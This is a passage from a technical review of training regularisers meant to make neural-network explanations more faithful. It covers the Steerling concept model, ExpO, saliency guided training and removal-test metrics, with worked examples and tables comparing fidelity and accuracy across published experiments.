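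These conditions don't rule out post-hoc explanations of a suitably trained model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be informative if training makes the model locally linear, and their definition of validity includes states that a regulariser has prepared the model to handle. ExpO therefore works towards both conditions, although a low average penalty doesn't guarantee a small error for every change.

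Madsen and colleagues add three more requirements for a model to count as inherently interpretable. The variables in the explanation must be part of the model's calculation, their descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for enough of the output. The second requirement matters because a variable labelled "sports" might also contain information about gender. Its score could correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label would be missing part of the reason.

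### What Steerling's training enforces

Just before it chooses a word, a language model has a list of numbers called a hidden state, which it converts into a score for every possible word. Steerling splits this hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

Known concepts have human-readable labels, while the model learns the unknown ones without labels. The conversion to word scores is linear, so each part adds separately to each word's score. Suppose a word's score is 5, with 2 from the concept "football", 1 from other known concepts, 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Removing "football" with everything else fixed lowers the score to exactly 3.

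This exactness guarantees less than it seems to. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the concepts from the hidden state, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. Mesomorphic networks have the same weakness, since their terms always add up to the right output too. Madsen and colleagues recognise the danger and use several training measures to make the split informative:

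- A concept loss trains the known concepts to match labels on passages of text.
- A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones leave out.
- An independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating information in the known ones.
- Training randomly drops parts of the residual, so the model learns not to depend on it.
- Training sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the correct ones, especially early on. This gives the predicted concepts less opportunity to carry information that their labels don't mention.

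All this requires a lot of annotation, while the regularisers in the previous sections need none. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a second model to label a corpus of over a trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Errors in these labels can carry over into the explanations.

The measure of how much of the output the concepts explain can also overstate how interpretable a model is, because it counts known and unknown concepts together. A model could score highly while relying mostly on concepts that nobody has named. The share explained by known concepts alone would be more informative for someone who wants a readable explanation.

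Steerling enforces validity for input words differently. Its training replaces randomly chosen tokens with a special mask token, and the model learns to reconstruct the originals, so the mask becomes a familiar sign that a word is missing. Hiding a word to see how the output changes is then a fair test, which it usually isn't for a model trained only on complete text.

In practice, however, Madsen and colleagues score the input words with Integrated Gradients, using a path that runs from the mask to the actual word. The model was trained on the two ends of this path, but most of the path consists of mixtures of the mask and the word, which the masking procedure never produces. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the states on the path as ones that the model was trained on. Integrated Gradients is also a post-hoc explainer, so for input words Steerling uses the same strategy as the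 regularisers, which is to train a model so that an existing explainer works better on it.

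## Does a better fidelity score mean a more faithful explanation?

Sceptics accept that regularisers improve fidelity scores but doubt that better scores mean more faithful explanations, ones that identify the features the model's output depends on. Two NeurIPS reviewers raised this objection to the ExpO paper by Plumb and colleagues. One found its improvements "not very surprising", since training optimises the same metrics directly. The other wrote that the metrics "might not be sufficient to measure the proposed approach" and asked for others. The meta-reviewer did not mention the objection.

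### Training on the metric used for evaluation

The ExpO paper offers three replies. Plumb and colleagues computed all the scores on test data. They also scored explanations from MAPLE, which chooses its own neighbourhoods and plays no part in training. MAPLE's neighbourhood-fidelity error (NF) on the housing data fell from 0.066 to 0.033. They also ran a user study, in which people needed fewer steps to change one of the regularised model's predictions. They conclude that the metrics remain good proxies for interpretability even "after we directly optimize for them".

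The network is close to linear around test examples as well as training examples, and the gain appears with MAPLE as well as LIME. But both explainers fit linear models, and NF measures how well a linear model fits, so neither result can show whether NF is the right thing to measure. Only the user study uses a different measure, and even that is closely related to NF, because the task was to work out which changes would move the network's output.

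How much the circularity matters depends on what the explanation is for. If people want to predict the model's output for nearby inputs, NF on test data measures how well the explanation lets them do that. Training to reduce it is no more circular than training a classifier to make fewer errors and then reporting its accuracy. The circularity matters more when NF is a proxy for something else, such as whether the explanation picks out the right features. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes the general risk, known as Goodhart's law. A score may track quality well among existing systems, but that relationship may no longer hold once developers build systems mainly to raise the score.

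### What a low fidelity error says about the coefficients

For linear explanations, we can work out how closely NF is tied to faithfulness. Suppose the neighbourhood adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each feature, as in the ExpO experiments. Let the explanation have the value a at the input and the coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on, and let α and β₁, β₂ and so on be the same quantities for the best-fitting line. Then

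NF = (a − α)² + σ² · Σ (bⱼ − βⱼ)² + r,

where r is the error of the best line itself. No other terms appear, because the noise has mean zero and the residuals of the best line are uncorrelated with every feature.

This partly supports ExpO. If NF is zero, all three terms are zero, so the model is linear in the neighbourhood and the explanation has exactly the right coefficients. In the earlier example, the explanation looked faithful despite naming the wrong feature only because two features always moved together, and independent noise makes them vary separately.

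A low but nonzero NF guarantees much less. The ExpO tests used σ = 0.1, so the formula divides the squared errors in the coefficients by 100. In one of Plumb and colleagues' examples for the regularised wine model, the squares of LIME's eleven coefficients add up to about 0.20. If these coefficients are roughly right, an explanation that set them all to zero and got only the height of the line right would have an NF of about 0.002. LIME's average NF on this model was 0.0025, so an explanation that gives no weight to any feature of the wine could score slightly better than LIME does on average.

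The same flat line would score about 0.003 on the ordinary wine model, where LIME's average was 0.033. The reported improvement from 0.033 to 0.0025 must therefore come mostly from the height of the line, so it is weak evidence about the coefficients, which are the part people read. It would help to use a wider test neighbourhood, or a score that ignores the height and divides by the variance of the noise, like the scaled infidelity that Hammer and colleagues used for mesomorphic networks.

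### When the explanation describes a different model

A regulariser can also improve fidelity without improving the explanation. In the earlier example, regularised training moved the outputs from 1, 0 and 1 to 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6, which cut the error of the best line to a quarter of what it was. That line is flat at 2/3 both before and after, so the explanation is the same and the error fell because the outputs moved closer to it.

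A model that returns the same output for every input has perfect fidelity and stability, so fidelity scores mean little without the model's accuracy. Even with equal accuracy, the ordinary and regularised models may work differently. In the five wine examples, LIME's coefficient for volatile acidity was between −0.10 and −0.16 with the ordinary network and between −0.22 and −0.23 with the regularised one. Sulphates mattered more than volatile acidity for all five wines in the ordinary model, though only narrowly for one, and less for all five in the regularised model. Each explanation may be correct for its own model.

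If a developer has not yet chosen a model and the regularised network predicts as well as the ordinary one, there is usually no reason to prefer the ordinary one. The better explanations will then describe the network that makes the decisions. Regularising is less satisfactory for someone who wants to learn about wine, because two equally accurate models lead to conflicting conclusions about what matters.

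Regularisation doesn't help someone who wants to audit a model already in use. Suppose a bank's model has been rejecting applicants partly because of their postcode. An auditor who retrains it with a regulariser may get an equally accurate model that relies on income instead, with excellent explanations that don't mention postcodes. Those explanations don't show why the bank rejected last year's applicants. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of evaluation methods that retrain a model, since the retrained model isn't the one people wanted to explain.

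The auditor could instead train a regularised copy to imitate the bank's model. But the copy would only approximate the original, so the auditor would have to check whether the two agree on the cases that matter. The auditor would then have two models to troubleshoot, which is the problem Rudin raised.

### Better localisation with mixed removal tests

NF doesn't apply to heat maps, so researchers judge them by other measures, which often disagree. A clear example is the brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues, introduced in the section on masking. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to distinguish three types of tumour, with and without Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all of a patient's scans in the same fold.

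The CGC method crops or flips an image and its heat map in the same way. The CGC penalty is low if the heat map computed from the altered image resembles the altered heat map more than the heat maps of the other images in the batch do. Akter and colleagues used the radiologists' outlines of the tumours only for evaluation, not for training.

CGC raised the pointing game score, the share of cases in which the hottest pixel lies inside the tumour, from 27.24% to 36.02%. Accuracy went from 93.63% to 94.87%, which the paper doesn't treat as a real improvement. Among the removal tests, IROF, which removes whole regions in order of importance, stayed at 0.57. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. We would expect this if the CGC network stayed a little more confident on incomplete images, whichever pixels were missing,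 because that would raise both scores even if the ranking of the pixels were no better or worse.

The results for each tumour type also suggest that these scores depend on more than the heat maps. These are the averages for the ordinary network:

| Removal test | Meningioma | Glioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
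| IROF (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Meningiomas have the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, and pituitary tumours have the reverse. A network that tends to predict meningioma whenever a scan is badly damaged would produce this pattern with almost any heat map. Scores for a random ranking of the pixels would show how much of the pattern comes from this tendency, but Akter and colleagues don't report them.

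Localisation also differs most from the other results on pituitary tumours. The ordinary network classified about 95% of them correctly, but the hottest pixel in its Grad-CAM map was inside the tumour only 7% of the time. CGC raised this to 13%, and accuracy barely changed. The network may be using evidence outside the tumour, or the Grad-CAM map may be a poor guide to what the network uses, and localisation scores can't distinguish the two.

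The study has important limits. All runs used the same random seed, so the five folds show how much the results vary between groups of patients but not between training runs. Training could crop an image to as little as 8% of its area, which might remove the tumour completely. The authors showed a few flipped examples in which CGC seemed to make the heat maps more consistent, but they never measured consistency under cropping and flipping, which is what the penalty targets. They recommend measuring localisation, faithfulness and the targeted property separately, and reporting any disagreement instead of picking the favourable score.

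### A test with known shortcuts

In the brain scans, nobody knows for certain which pixels the network uses. Dembinsky and colleagues had more control in their November 2026 study because they built their own images of clothing, with 20,000 in each training set. The shortcut was a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. They trained two kinds of network, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, and ran six explainers on them, including LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency.

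The penalties in this study use reference rationales, which are outlines of the clothing that specify where the evidence should be. They therefore need annotation, unlike ExpO, saliency guided training and CGC. The study is still useful here because it measures, without an explainer, what a network relies on. Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut. A network that does well on the clothing images and badly on the shortcut images relies on the clothing.

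Penalising the saliency maps mainly changed where the saliency fell, while training on copies of the images that show only the clothing improved accuracy more (see the section on masking). The accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because the authors chose each regularisation weight by its accuracy on test images with random shortcuts.

The faithfulness results are harder to interpret. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, training on clothing-only copies made the ResNet18 more accurate on random backgrounds and more reliant on the clothing. But the faithfulness score fell for all six explainers. Something similar happened with the coloured square when all the penalties were combined.

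The score in question compares removing pixels in order of importance with removing them in the reverse order:

Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the network still predicts the same class after i steps of removing pixels, most important first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same but with the least important pixels removed first, and n is the number of steps. A higher score is better, and the early steps count most.

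Training a network to cope better with missing pixels can lower its score even when the explanation stays the same. Suppose there are four steps, which gives weights of 1, 0.42, 0.125 and 0.016. At first, the network changes its prediction at the first step when the most important pixels are removed first, and at the third step when the least important are removed first, so the score is 1 + 0.42 = 1.42. If training then makes the prediction last one step longer in both orders, the score falls to 0.42 + 0.125 = 0.55.

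This may have happened in the background experiment. The clothing-only copies replaced the background with the average colour, and the removal test also replaced pixels with the average, so the network had already been trained on that kind of damage. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because a version of the test that added noise to the pixels gave similar results.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest another cause for the result of the coloured-square experiment. The penalties may have shifted the heat maps towards the clothing more than they shifted the network's actual reliance, so the maps became less accurate about the network's remaining reliance on the square. Before training with the penalties, a map that highlighted the square could score very well because the network did depend on it. A heat map can therefore get a good faithfulness score even when the model uses the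 wrong evidence, and a lower score after regularisation doesn't prove that the model got worse.

### Removal tests on unfamiliar inputs

Removal tests have a more basic problem, which is that the altered inputs may look nothing like the training data. The paper on saliency guided training includes a direct test of how much this matters. Ismail and colleagues removed the most salient pixels from handwritten digits and measured the accuracy of an ordinary network in three ways:

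1. They replaced the pixels with black, the colour of the background.
2. They replaced the pixels with the average pixel value.
3. They did the same as in the second version but retrained the network on the altered images, as in ROAR.

The three accuracy curves differed. Ismail and colleagues treat the black version as the correct one, because black pixels carry no information in this dataset and the network was trained on many of them. They conclude that removal tests may be unreliable unless we know which values are uninformative. For images, they therefore ran their own removal test only on digits, where saliency guided training made accuracy fall faster with every saliency method they tried.

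Even black pixels are not perfectly neutral replacements in images of digits, because a digit with holes in its strokes is unusual and erasing part of an 8 can turn it into a 3. Choosing a replacement colour is much harder for photographs, which have no colour that represents an empty area.

The replacement value also changes what a removal test measures. Take the model x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 1). If we replace features with 0, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 1. If we instead use typical values of 2.5 and −2, the drops are 0.5 and 3, so x₂ becomes the more important feature. Both calculations are correct, because importance is always relative to some alternative. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explainers under deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to this choice. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study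 on breast MRI, adds that results also depend on the size of the removed regions and on whether the test uses the predicted class or the correct one.

Text has the same problem, and it may explain some odd results from the ERASER benchmark. For sufficiency, where lower is better, Ismail and colleagues give six results per dataset, from three saliency methods with and without saliency guided training, and one result for randomly selected words:

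| Dataset | Random words | Range of the six saliency results |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.294 | 0.002–0.054 |
| FEVER | 0.003 | 0.004–0.012 |
| e-SNLI | 0.366 | 0.387–0.476 |

All six saliency methods did far better than chance on the movie reviews, but random words beat them all on FEVER and e-SNLI. The FEVER scores are all so close to zero that the test can hardly separate good explanations from bad ones, because almost no deletion changes the network's prediction much. On e-SNLI the scores are large, but the texts are so short that keeping a small percentage of the words leaves only fragments. The paper suggests that shrinking the text so much may itself disturb the network.

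Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found that an ordinary removal test sometimes ranked completely random explanations above ones that matched the known correct answer. They checked the tests by adding increasing amounts of random error to a good explainer, so they knew how the versions should rank. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) instead runs the metrics on transparent models whose true explanation is known, so any error a metric reports for that explanation comes from the metric itself. Both checks are useful for choosing a metric, but a metric that passes them on one model may behave differently on a network that a regulariser has changed.

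### Does training on masked inputs repair the test?

If the trouble is that the network has never seen incomplete inputs, an obvious remedy is to train it on some. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue carefully for this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that when a given trained model's confidence drops, the cause is not in doubt, because only the input changed. A question about what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar is about a different model.

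They object to unfamiliar inputs because the score then depends on things nobody expects it to measure. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and we explain its predictions by replacing the word with a mask symbol. This symbol never appeared in training, so the network's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and similar details. Every importance score then depends on that arbitrary output.

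Hase and colleagues therefore add a copy of every training text, with most of the words hidden at random and the label unchanged. This made the language model BERT up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on incomplete texts, but it also changed the explanation scores. The results below, in percentage points, are for SNLI (pairs of sentences) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

| Dataset and explainer | Sufficiency, ordinary (low is good) | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary (high is good) | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
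|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20 | 27 | 82 | 75 |
| SNLI, Integrated Gradients | 44 | 33 | 34 | 43 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2 | −2 | 52 | 36 |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 21 | 9 | 17 | 12 |

On SNLI, both scores got worse for LIME and better for Integrated Gradients. On BoolQ, sufficiency improved and comprehensiveness got worse for both explainers. Comprehensiveness may have fallen because a network trained to predict from whatever words remain loses less confidence when the most important ones are removed.

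This experiment trained models with random masking and no interpretability regulariser, yet some scores changed by more than ten points. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring the ordinary models as "more easily explained" just because they often scored better. The same warning applies when a regularised model scores better than an ordinary one but only the regularised model was trained on masked inputs.

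Saliency guided training is particularly hard to evaluate because it hides only low-ranked words. The network trains on texts like those in the sufficiency test, but not on texts missing their most important words, so its comprehensiveness scores still come from unfamiliar inputs.

Random masking treats the two tests more evenly. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, make the best case for it as a repair. They leave half of each training batch intact and hide between 0% and 100% of the words in the other half. Before scoring an explanation, they test statistically whether masked texts still produce unusual internal activations in the network. They then hide the most important words step by step, recomputing the ranking each time. They count an explanation as faithful only if performance falls further than it does when they hide randomly chosen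 words. Finding no problem with the statistical test doesn't prove there is none, but few other studies check at all. The approach also meets the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues set for Steerling, at least for inputs with hidden words.

All this changes the model before anyone has explained it, so it doesn't help an auditor. F-Fidelity leaves the original model unchanged and fine-tunes a copy on randomly masked inputs for use in the test. The masks don't depend on the explainer, which avoids a weakness of ROAR, where the choice of which pixels to remove can reveal the answer. For instance, if an explainer marks exactly the outline of a bird, the retrained network can recognise the bird from the shape of the hole.

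F-Fidelity also limits how many pixels the test removes. If fine-tuning removed at most 10% of the pixels in a 1,000-pixel image, the test removes at most 100, even if the explanation marks 400 as important. It draws those 100 at random from the 400. This makes the test images more like those used in fine-tuning, but the removed pixels may still be closer together than pixels drawn from the whole image. The score also measures how the fine-tuned copy responds, which may differ from how the original model does.

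Testing a network on familiar inputs solves only part of the problem when training can affect the score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency compare a network's output on a complete text with its output on a partial one. Users see only the output for the complete text, and a developer can leave that unchanged while altering the output for the partial text. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated this with movie reviews, where comprehensiveness for one explainer rose from 0.18 to 0.89 while the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. Training can also make explanations hide features that the model relies on. The penalty in saliency guided training also acts on outputs for partial inputs, so it can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the explanations, although nobody has suggested that the method was meant to manipulate scores or explanations.

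It would be fairer to train both networks on the same randomly masked inputs, add the interpretability penalty to only one, and then score each explanation against a random ranking on the same network. The X-SHIELD experiments came close to this with their random-masking control, and some of the REGEX results include random rankings for both networks. Ismail and colleagues list only one random score per dataset, so their gains on the movie reviews may come both from better rankings and from the network becoming less sensitive to missing words.

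## Does better explanation quality cost accuracy?

Plumb and colleagues report that ExpO slightly improved test accuracy, and papers on most of the later methods report little or no loss, even though a regulariser gives training a second goal besides predicting well. There are good reasons to expect a small penalty to have little effect on accuracy, but they don't extend to large penalties.

### Why the first gains cost least

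Suppose the input x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is x². The model is ax² + bx + c, so ordinary training finds a = 1 and b = c = 0, which gives a model with no errors. We then add the penalty γ · NF, where NF is the neighbourhood-fidelity error of the best local line and σ = 0.5.

The best line misses the curve x² by a mean squared error of 2σ⁴, so it misses ax² by 2a²σ⁴, whatever the input. The terms bx + c are linear and add nothing to this. Training can therefore keep b at 0 and set c to 1 − a, which keeps the average output correct. What remains of the prediction error is (1 − a)² times the variance of x², which is 2. The total loss is

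2(1 − a)² + 2γσ⁴a²,

and it is lowest at a = 1/(1 + γσ⁴).

| γ | a | Fall in NF | Extra squared error | As a share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.941 | 11% | 0.007 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 36% | 0.08 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 64 | 0.2 | 96% | 1.28 | 64% |

Going from γ = 1 to γ = 16 makes the improvement in NF about seven times as large and the increase in prediction loss about seventy times as large. This happens because ordinary training stops at the minimum of the prediction loss, where the slope is zero. A small step ε away from a = 1 raises the prediction loss by 2ε² and lowers NF by almost 4σ⁴ε, so halving the step roughly halves the improvement in NF but quarters the increase in prediction loss.

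The same holds for any smooth penalty that ordinary training hasn't already minimised. Improving explanation quality at first with little loss of accuracy is therefore not evidence that accuracy and interpretability are especially compatible.

### When a penalty improves accuracy

The example assumes unlimited data. With limited data a network also fits noise, and a penalty may then lower the test error. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) analyse the general case in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They treat interpretability as a constraint without trying to define it, and the learner must choose from a subset of models that somebody considers interpretable. One of their examples is the set of classifiers that sparse linear predictors approximate well, which is close to what ExpO aims for.

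They split the error of the learned model into two parts:

- **Approximation error** is the error of the best model in the set. A smaller set can't lower it.
- **Estimation error** is the additional error from choosing the wrong model because the data are limited. A smaller set often lowers it.

An interpretability constraint lowers accuracy if it raises the approximation error by more than it reduces the estimation error. If there is far more data than the full set of models requires, the estimation error is already small, so the constraint can do little to reduce it. With a moderate amount of data, the constraint can either raise or lower accuracy.

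Suppose that in the x² example the training data give an estimate of a that is right on average but has a random error with variance 0.1. Without a penalty, the extra squared error on test data is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the penalty multiplies the estimate by s, this becomes

2 · (0.1s² + (1 − s)²).

With γ = 1, s is 0.941 and the extra error drops to 0.18, so the regularised model is easier to explain and more accurate. With γ = 16, the extra error rises to 0.55.

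Although a regulariser is a penalty rather than a constraint, the model that minimises loss plus penalty also has the lowest training loss among all models whose penalty is no higher than its own. Any model with a lower loss and no higher penalty would have a lower total. A more important difference is that Dziugaite and colleagues assume that which models count as interpretable doesn't depend on the training data, whereas ExpO measures its penalty around the training inputs. Their theory is therefore a useful guide to ExpO, but it isn't guaranteed to apply.

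The theory also suggests that a constraint is more likely to hurt accuracy on tasks that an ordinary network already solves almost perfectly. With m examples and a set of models of flexibility C, the usual upper bound on the estimation error shrinks like √(C/m). If the best model in the set makes almost no errors, a better bound applies, which shrinks like C/m. If C/m = 0.01, the two bounds are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors. A constraint that cuts C to a quarter but excludes every near-perfect model would then worsen the bound from 0.01 to 0.05. These are bounds rather than actual errors, but they are a reason for more caution on such tasks.

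### Many models with similar accuracy

The approximation error needn't rise if one of the most accurate models is also easy to explain. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) therefore defines the trade-off as arising only when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones, and measures it by the accuracy lost.

Many different models often have about the same error, which Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this effect removes the trade-off on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. If the set of good models is large enough to contain everything within some distance of a complicated function, it probably also contains smoother and simpler functions. She says noise helps because it makes complicated models generalise badly, so people switch to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that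 class performs about equally well.

The x² example shows a related effect of noise. Suppose we accept any model whose error is within 1% of the lowest possible. If the label noise has variance 2, a can fall to 0.9, which reduces NF by 19%. If the variance is 18, a can fall to 0.7, which reduces NF by 51%.

Rudin saw this when she predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and electrical records. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, but she could discuss the logistic regression with the power engineers, whose comments helped to correct the data. She adds that the effect may be weaker in problems where the input fully determines the label, such as deciding whether a picture contains a chair, and that complex neural networks dominate these problems.

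*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the link more cautiously, as a correlation between having many good models and having simple accurate ones. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) offers a theorem whose condition has the same form as a calculation for random draws. If a share r of all models is nearly optimal, the chance that k independent draws all miss them is (1 − r)ᵏ, so with 100 draws, a share of 4.5% gives a 99% chance of at least one hit. To link accurate models to faithful explanations, the paper assumes that unfaithfulness adds prediction error. That is plausible if the explanation itself generates the predictions, but an ordinary network can predict very well while LIME describes it badly.

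This argument explains why a penalty may leave accuracy intact on noisy tabular data, but it also weakens the case for regularisers, because a short scorecard or a small tree may predict just as well on the same data and need no explainer. Madsen and colleagues also see the abundance of good models as a problem for explanation, because even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary if training could just as well have produced a different model.

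### What the experiments found

The table below collects the main results for the ExpO regressions (Plumb et al.), saliency guided training (Ismail et al.), X-SHIELD (Sevillano et al.), Local Fidelity Regularisation, or LFR (Hammer et al.), the brain scans (Akter et al.) and the myeloma patients (Rachidi et al.). The regression targets have variance 1, so a squared error of 0.49 means the model leaves 49% of the variance unexplained. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Higher is better for every score except squared error.

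| Method and data | Score | Ordinary | Regularised | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, autompgs | Squared error | 0.14 | 0.13 | ExpO-1D 0.13, L1 0.12 |
| ExpO, communities | Squared error | 0.49 | 0.46 | ExpO-1D 0.55, L1 0.46 |
| ExpO, day | Squared error | 0.001 | 0.000002 | ExpO-1D 0.006, L1 0.00002 |
| ExpO, housing | Squared error | 0.14 | 0.15 | ExpO-1D 0.15, L1 0.15 |
| ExpO, music | Squared error | 0.72 | 0.67 | ExpO-1D 0.74, L1 0.68 |
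| ExpO, winequality-red | Squared error | 0.65 | 0.64 | ExpO-1D 0.66, L1 0.67 |
| ExpO, MSD | Squared error | 0.583 | 0.557 | ExpO-1D 0.548 |
| ExpO, SUPPORT2 | Accuracy | 83.0% | 83.4% | ExpO-1D 82.0% |
| Saliency guided, MNIST | Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.3% | |
| Saliency guided, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 92.0% | 91.5% | |
| Saliency guided, 260 bird species | Accuracy | 96.6% | 96.9% | |
| Saliency guided, Movie Reviews | Accuracy | 88.9% | 89.8% | |
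| Saliency guided, FEVER | Accuracy | 72.3% | 72.6% | |
| Saliency guided, e-SNLI | Accuracy | 90.3% | 90.7% | |
| X-SHIELD, mean of 14 comparisons | Accuracy | 89.8% | 90.7% | Random masking 90.6% |
| LFR, mean of 7 datasets | AUROC | 0.808 | 0.818 | CatBoost 0.829, logistic regression 0.820 |
| CGC, brain scans | Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | |
| Medical penalties, myeloma | Accuracy | 0.689 | up to 0.721 | Two-feature logistic regression 0.697 |

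None of the main methods lost much accuracy. The largest loss for ExpO-Fidelity was 0.01, on the housing data. But the accuracy gains are weak evidence that regularising for explanation quality has a special benefit. An L1 penalty matches ExpO's error of 0.46 on "communities" and does slightly better than ExpO on "autompgs". The baseline networks had neither kind of penalty, so any regulariser would probably have produced part of ExpO's gain. There are no L1 results for MSD, the largest dataset.

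ExpO-1D, the version that needs less computation, had more mixed results. It had the lowest error on MSD, but on "communities" the error rose from 0.49 to 0.55, and on SUPPORT2 accuracy fell by a percentage point. Both losses look real. Plumb and colleagues label the spread of their results as standard errors, but several differences they mark as significant would be significant only if the figures are standard deviations. If they are, both losses are several times larger than chance would explain.

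Saliency guided training raised accuracy on four of the six datasets and lowered it on two, always by less than a percentage point. The gain on Movie Reviews is about two of the 200 test reviews, and the loss on CIFAR-10 is 50 of 10,000 images. Ismail and colleagues also tested the method on ten artificial time-series datasets, but every network scored 99% or 100% with or without it, so these results can't show whether it lowers accuracy.

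X-SHIELD was more accurate than ordinary training in 13 of 14 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.9 points over all 14. The version that hides random squares gained 0.8 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from hiding any parts of the image, which makes overfitting harder.

LFR raised the mean AUROC of mesomorphic networks from 0.808 to 0.818. It improved AUROC on five datasets and reduced it on two, from 0.794 to 0.784 on a credit-risk dataset and from 0.787 to 0.752 on one with 1,636 features. Hammer and colleagues call the result competitive with the best black-box methods, including CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and reached 0.829. Logistic regression, the simplest method in their comparison, reached 0.820. On these seven datasets, a standard logistic regression would therefore have provided readable coefficients without lowering mean AUROC relative to the mesomorphic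 networks with LFR, as Rudin would predict.

The myeloma results are similar. A logistic regression with only age and one enzyme got 69.7% of the test patients right, and the unregularised network got 68.9%. With 122 test patients, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about four points, so the differences in that row are little evidence that any model is more accurate than another.

### How the choice of weight shapes the claim

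Plumb and colleagues first picked the architecture with the lowest validation loss for the ordinary network. They then added the penalty to it at six different strengths and kept the strength with the lowest validation loss. Finally, they retrained both models and scored them on test data. This procedure is sound and does not bias the test errors downward, but it favours penalty strengths that do not reduce accuracy. In the x² example with unlimited data, it would always choose the smallest strength tried.

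The range of weights was also narrow, from 0.001 to 0.1. These weights are relative, so 0.1 means that the penalty counts a tenth as much as the prediction loss on one batch at the start of training. The experiments therefore support the claim that some weight improves LIME's scores with little or no loss of accuracy, but not the stronger claim that users can get as much fidelity as they need without losing accuracy.

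Still, the selection rule makes the fidelity gains more impressive. A weight chosen purely for prediction might have improved NF by only a few percent, but on the housing data it reduced LIME's NF by 59% while the squared error rose by 0.01. In the x² example, a 59% reduction would raise the squared error by 0.13 in the same units. The comparison is rough, because LIME's error isn't the error of the best line, but it suggests that most of the curvature ExpO removed from the housing network wasn't helping the predictions.

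X-SHIELD's results call for more caution, because Sevillano and colleagues appear to have chosen the masking share using the test data. They tried at least eight shares on most datasets and report the test score of the best one for each network, whereas ordinary training got a single attempt. The paper describes using the validation set only to choose which epoch's weights to keep. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of eight equivalent runs will beat a single run by about 0.4 points on average.

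ImageNet is the exception, because its size allowed only one share, 3%, to be tried. One network gained 1.0 points and the other 0.4, or 0.2 going by the lower score in a second table in the paper. So selection probably inflates the average without accounting for all of it. The myeloma figure of 0.721 has the same weakness, because it is the best test score among the regularised networks.

Hammer and colleagues recommend a different rule for LFR, which maximises the average of a prediction score, such as AUROC, and a fidelity ratio,

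I(0) / (I(γ) + I(0)),

where I(γ) is the infidelity on validation data at weight γ. Without a penalty the ratio is 0.5, and if the penalty cuts infidelity to a tenth it is 0.91. That improvement would outweigh a fall in AUROC of up to 0.41, so the rule could in principle accept a far worse classifier. They report that this didn't happen, because the weights with better fidelity mostly had a higher AUROC too.

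For the real datasets, they describe tuning every method for validation AUROC, but this led to a weight of γ = 20 on the two datasets with the most features, where a weight such as 0.5 did noticeably better on test data. Validation scores are noisy when a table has hundreds of columns, so a user may lose accuracy for the sake of fidelity without having chosen to.

### What stronger penalties do

The trade-off is clearest for the breast cancer model in the comparison with SENN, where a stronger ExpO penalty cut LIME's NF by a factor of almost 30 but lowered accuracy from 99% to 92%. Plumb and colleagues also plot error against NF for several weights on the housing data, and they call the ability to choose a point on that curve one of ExpO's main contributions. For most of their datasets, however, they report only the point they selected using validation.

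How much a strong penalty can lower accuracy depends on the kind of model it pulls towards. Of the two myeloma penalties, the alignment penalty left accuracy roughly unchanged at weights from 1 to 8, since its two-feature logistic regression was already as accurate as the network. The stage penalty lowered accuracy fairly steadily, apart from a small recovery at a weight of 2, and a network trained on that penalty alone got only 63.1% right. Rachidi and colleagues suggest that this penalty suppresses real differences between patients in the same stage.

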